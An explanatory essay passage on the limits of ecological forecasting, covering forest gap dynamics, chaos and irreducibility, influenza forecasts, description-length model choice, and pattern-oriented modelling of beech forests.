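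The mix of species in a forest is an ecological counterpart to the gas law. When an old tree falls, ecologists may be unable to predict which species will fill the gap, but they can roughly predict the forest's overall composition. Suppose beech fills each gap with a probability of 60 percent. A forecast for one gap will be wrong at least 40 percent of the time, but over 10,000 independent gaps, beech's share will almost always be within about one percentage point of 60 percent.

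Real gaps aren't independent, because trees drop seeds into nearby gaps and shade them. If the 10,000 gaps formed 25 neighbourhoods, each taken over completely by one species, the margin would grow to about 20 points. Beckage and colleagues suspect that most ecosystems are of this intermediate kind, with too many parts to follow one by one but not enough independent ones for averages to be reliable.

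Chaos limits forecasts too, since small errors in measuring the present can grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only 20 days. Beckage and colleagues think ecosystems are also computationally irreducible, which would prevent prediction even from perfect measurements. They point out that species interact in many ways, that nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter, and that living things keep creating opportunities for others, as trees did for animals that live in them.

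Beckage and colleagues use invasive species as their example of failed prediction. Ecologists have long tried to predict which introduced species will displace native ones, but have mostly explained invasions afterwards. The paper attributes this to irreducibility, but much of its argument is that nobody has observed the new species in its new surroundings. That lack of data would prevent accurate forecasts even if the underlying process were simple.

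Pennekamp (2017) contrasts this pessimism with research in which mechanistic models predicted ecological variables accurately. Beckage and colleagues also conjectured that forecasts get worse as ecosystems become more complex, up to some threshold. But Limberger, Daugaard and colleagues found that diversity does not necessarily make forecasts worse (*Mixed Evidence for Species Diversity Affecting Ecological Forecasts in Constant Versus Declining Light*). It might even help when conditions change, by cushioning the sudden rise or collapse of particular groups. A short rule can also be true and still predict little. According to *Predicting ecosystem metaphenome from community metagenome*, biodiversity typically explains less than 10 percent of the variation in how well ecosystems function in experiments.

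Forecasting influenza has been a clearer success. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* cites forecasts by Jeffrey Shaman and Alicia Karspeck that predicted the peak of an outbreak up to seven weeks ahead, even though the spread of disease can be chaotic. Their model tracks how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered, and they kept correcting it with new estimates of infections. It can't identify who will fall ill, and it is useful only up to its forecast horizon, the point after which predictions are too poor for their purpose.

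### How much detail to keep

An ecologist who leaves out too much gets a model that misses what matters, while one who includes everything gets a model with more parameters than the data can determine. Beckmann puts this choice in terms of description length. The best model M of some data D minimises

L(D | M) + w × L(M),

where L(M) is the length of the model, L(D | M) is the length of what must still be recorded about the data given the model, and w says how much a short model is worth. Suppose that adding storms to a forest model takes 500 bits and shortens the record of its errors by 2,000. The addition is worthwhile if w is below 4. Someone who has to teach the model to others may want a higher w than someone who only runs it on a computer.

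Ecologists rarely calculate such lengths. Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005), in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*, describe a more practical strategy for simulations that follow individual trees, animals or people:

1. Choose several patterns observed in the real system, preferably at different scales.
2. Include only the parts and processes that a model needs to be able to produce those patterns.
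3. Simulate rival rules for how individuals behave, and reject those that fail to reproduce the patterns.
4. Test the surviving model on patterns that played no part in building it.

In one application, researchers asked how herdsmen choose farmers for grazing contracts. A rule that put friendship first matched the observed pattern, while one that put cost first did not. *Predictive systems ecology* recommends testing a model's parts in a similar way, by repeatedly adding or removing a component and comparing the result with data. It also suggests keeping different versions of the model for different purposes, since a process that matters for one prediction may be irrelevant to another.

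Volker Grimm and other ecologists built a model of Central European beech forests in this way. Natural beech forests form a mosaic of patches, some full of young trees, some with a closed canopy and some in decay. To reproduce the mosaic, the model had to divide the forest into small squares and several layers of height, but it didn't need the chemistry of leaves. It also produced realistic ages for the canopy trees, although the ecologists had not used those ages to build it. Several rival models may still fit the same patterns, just as several circuits can fit one network. Getting the range of ages right also doesn't let the model predict which tree will fall next.
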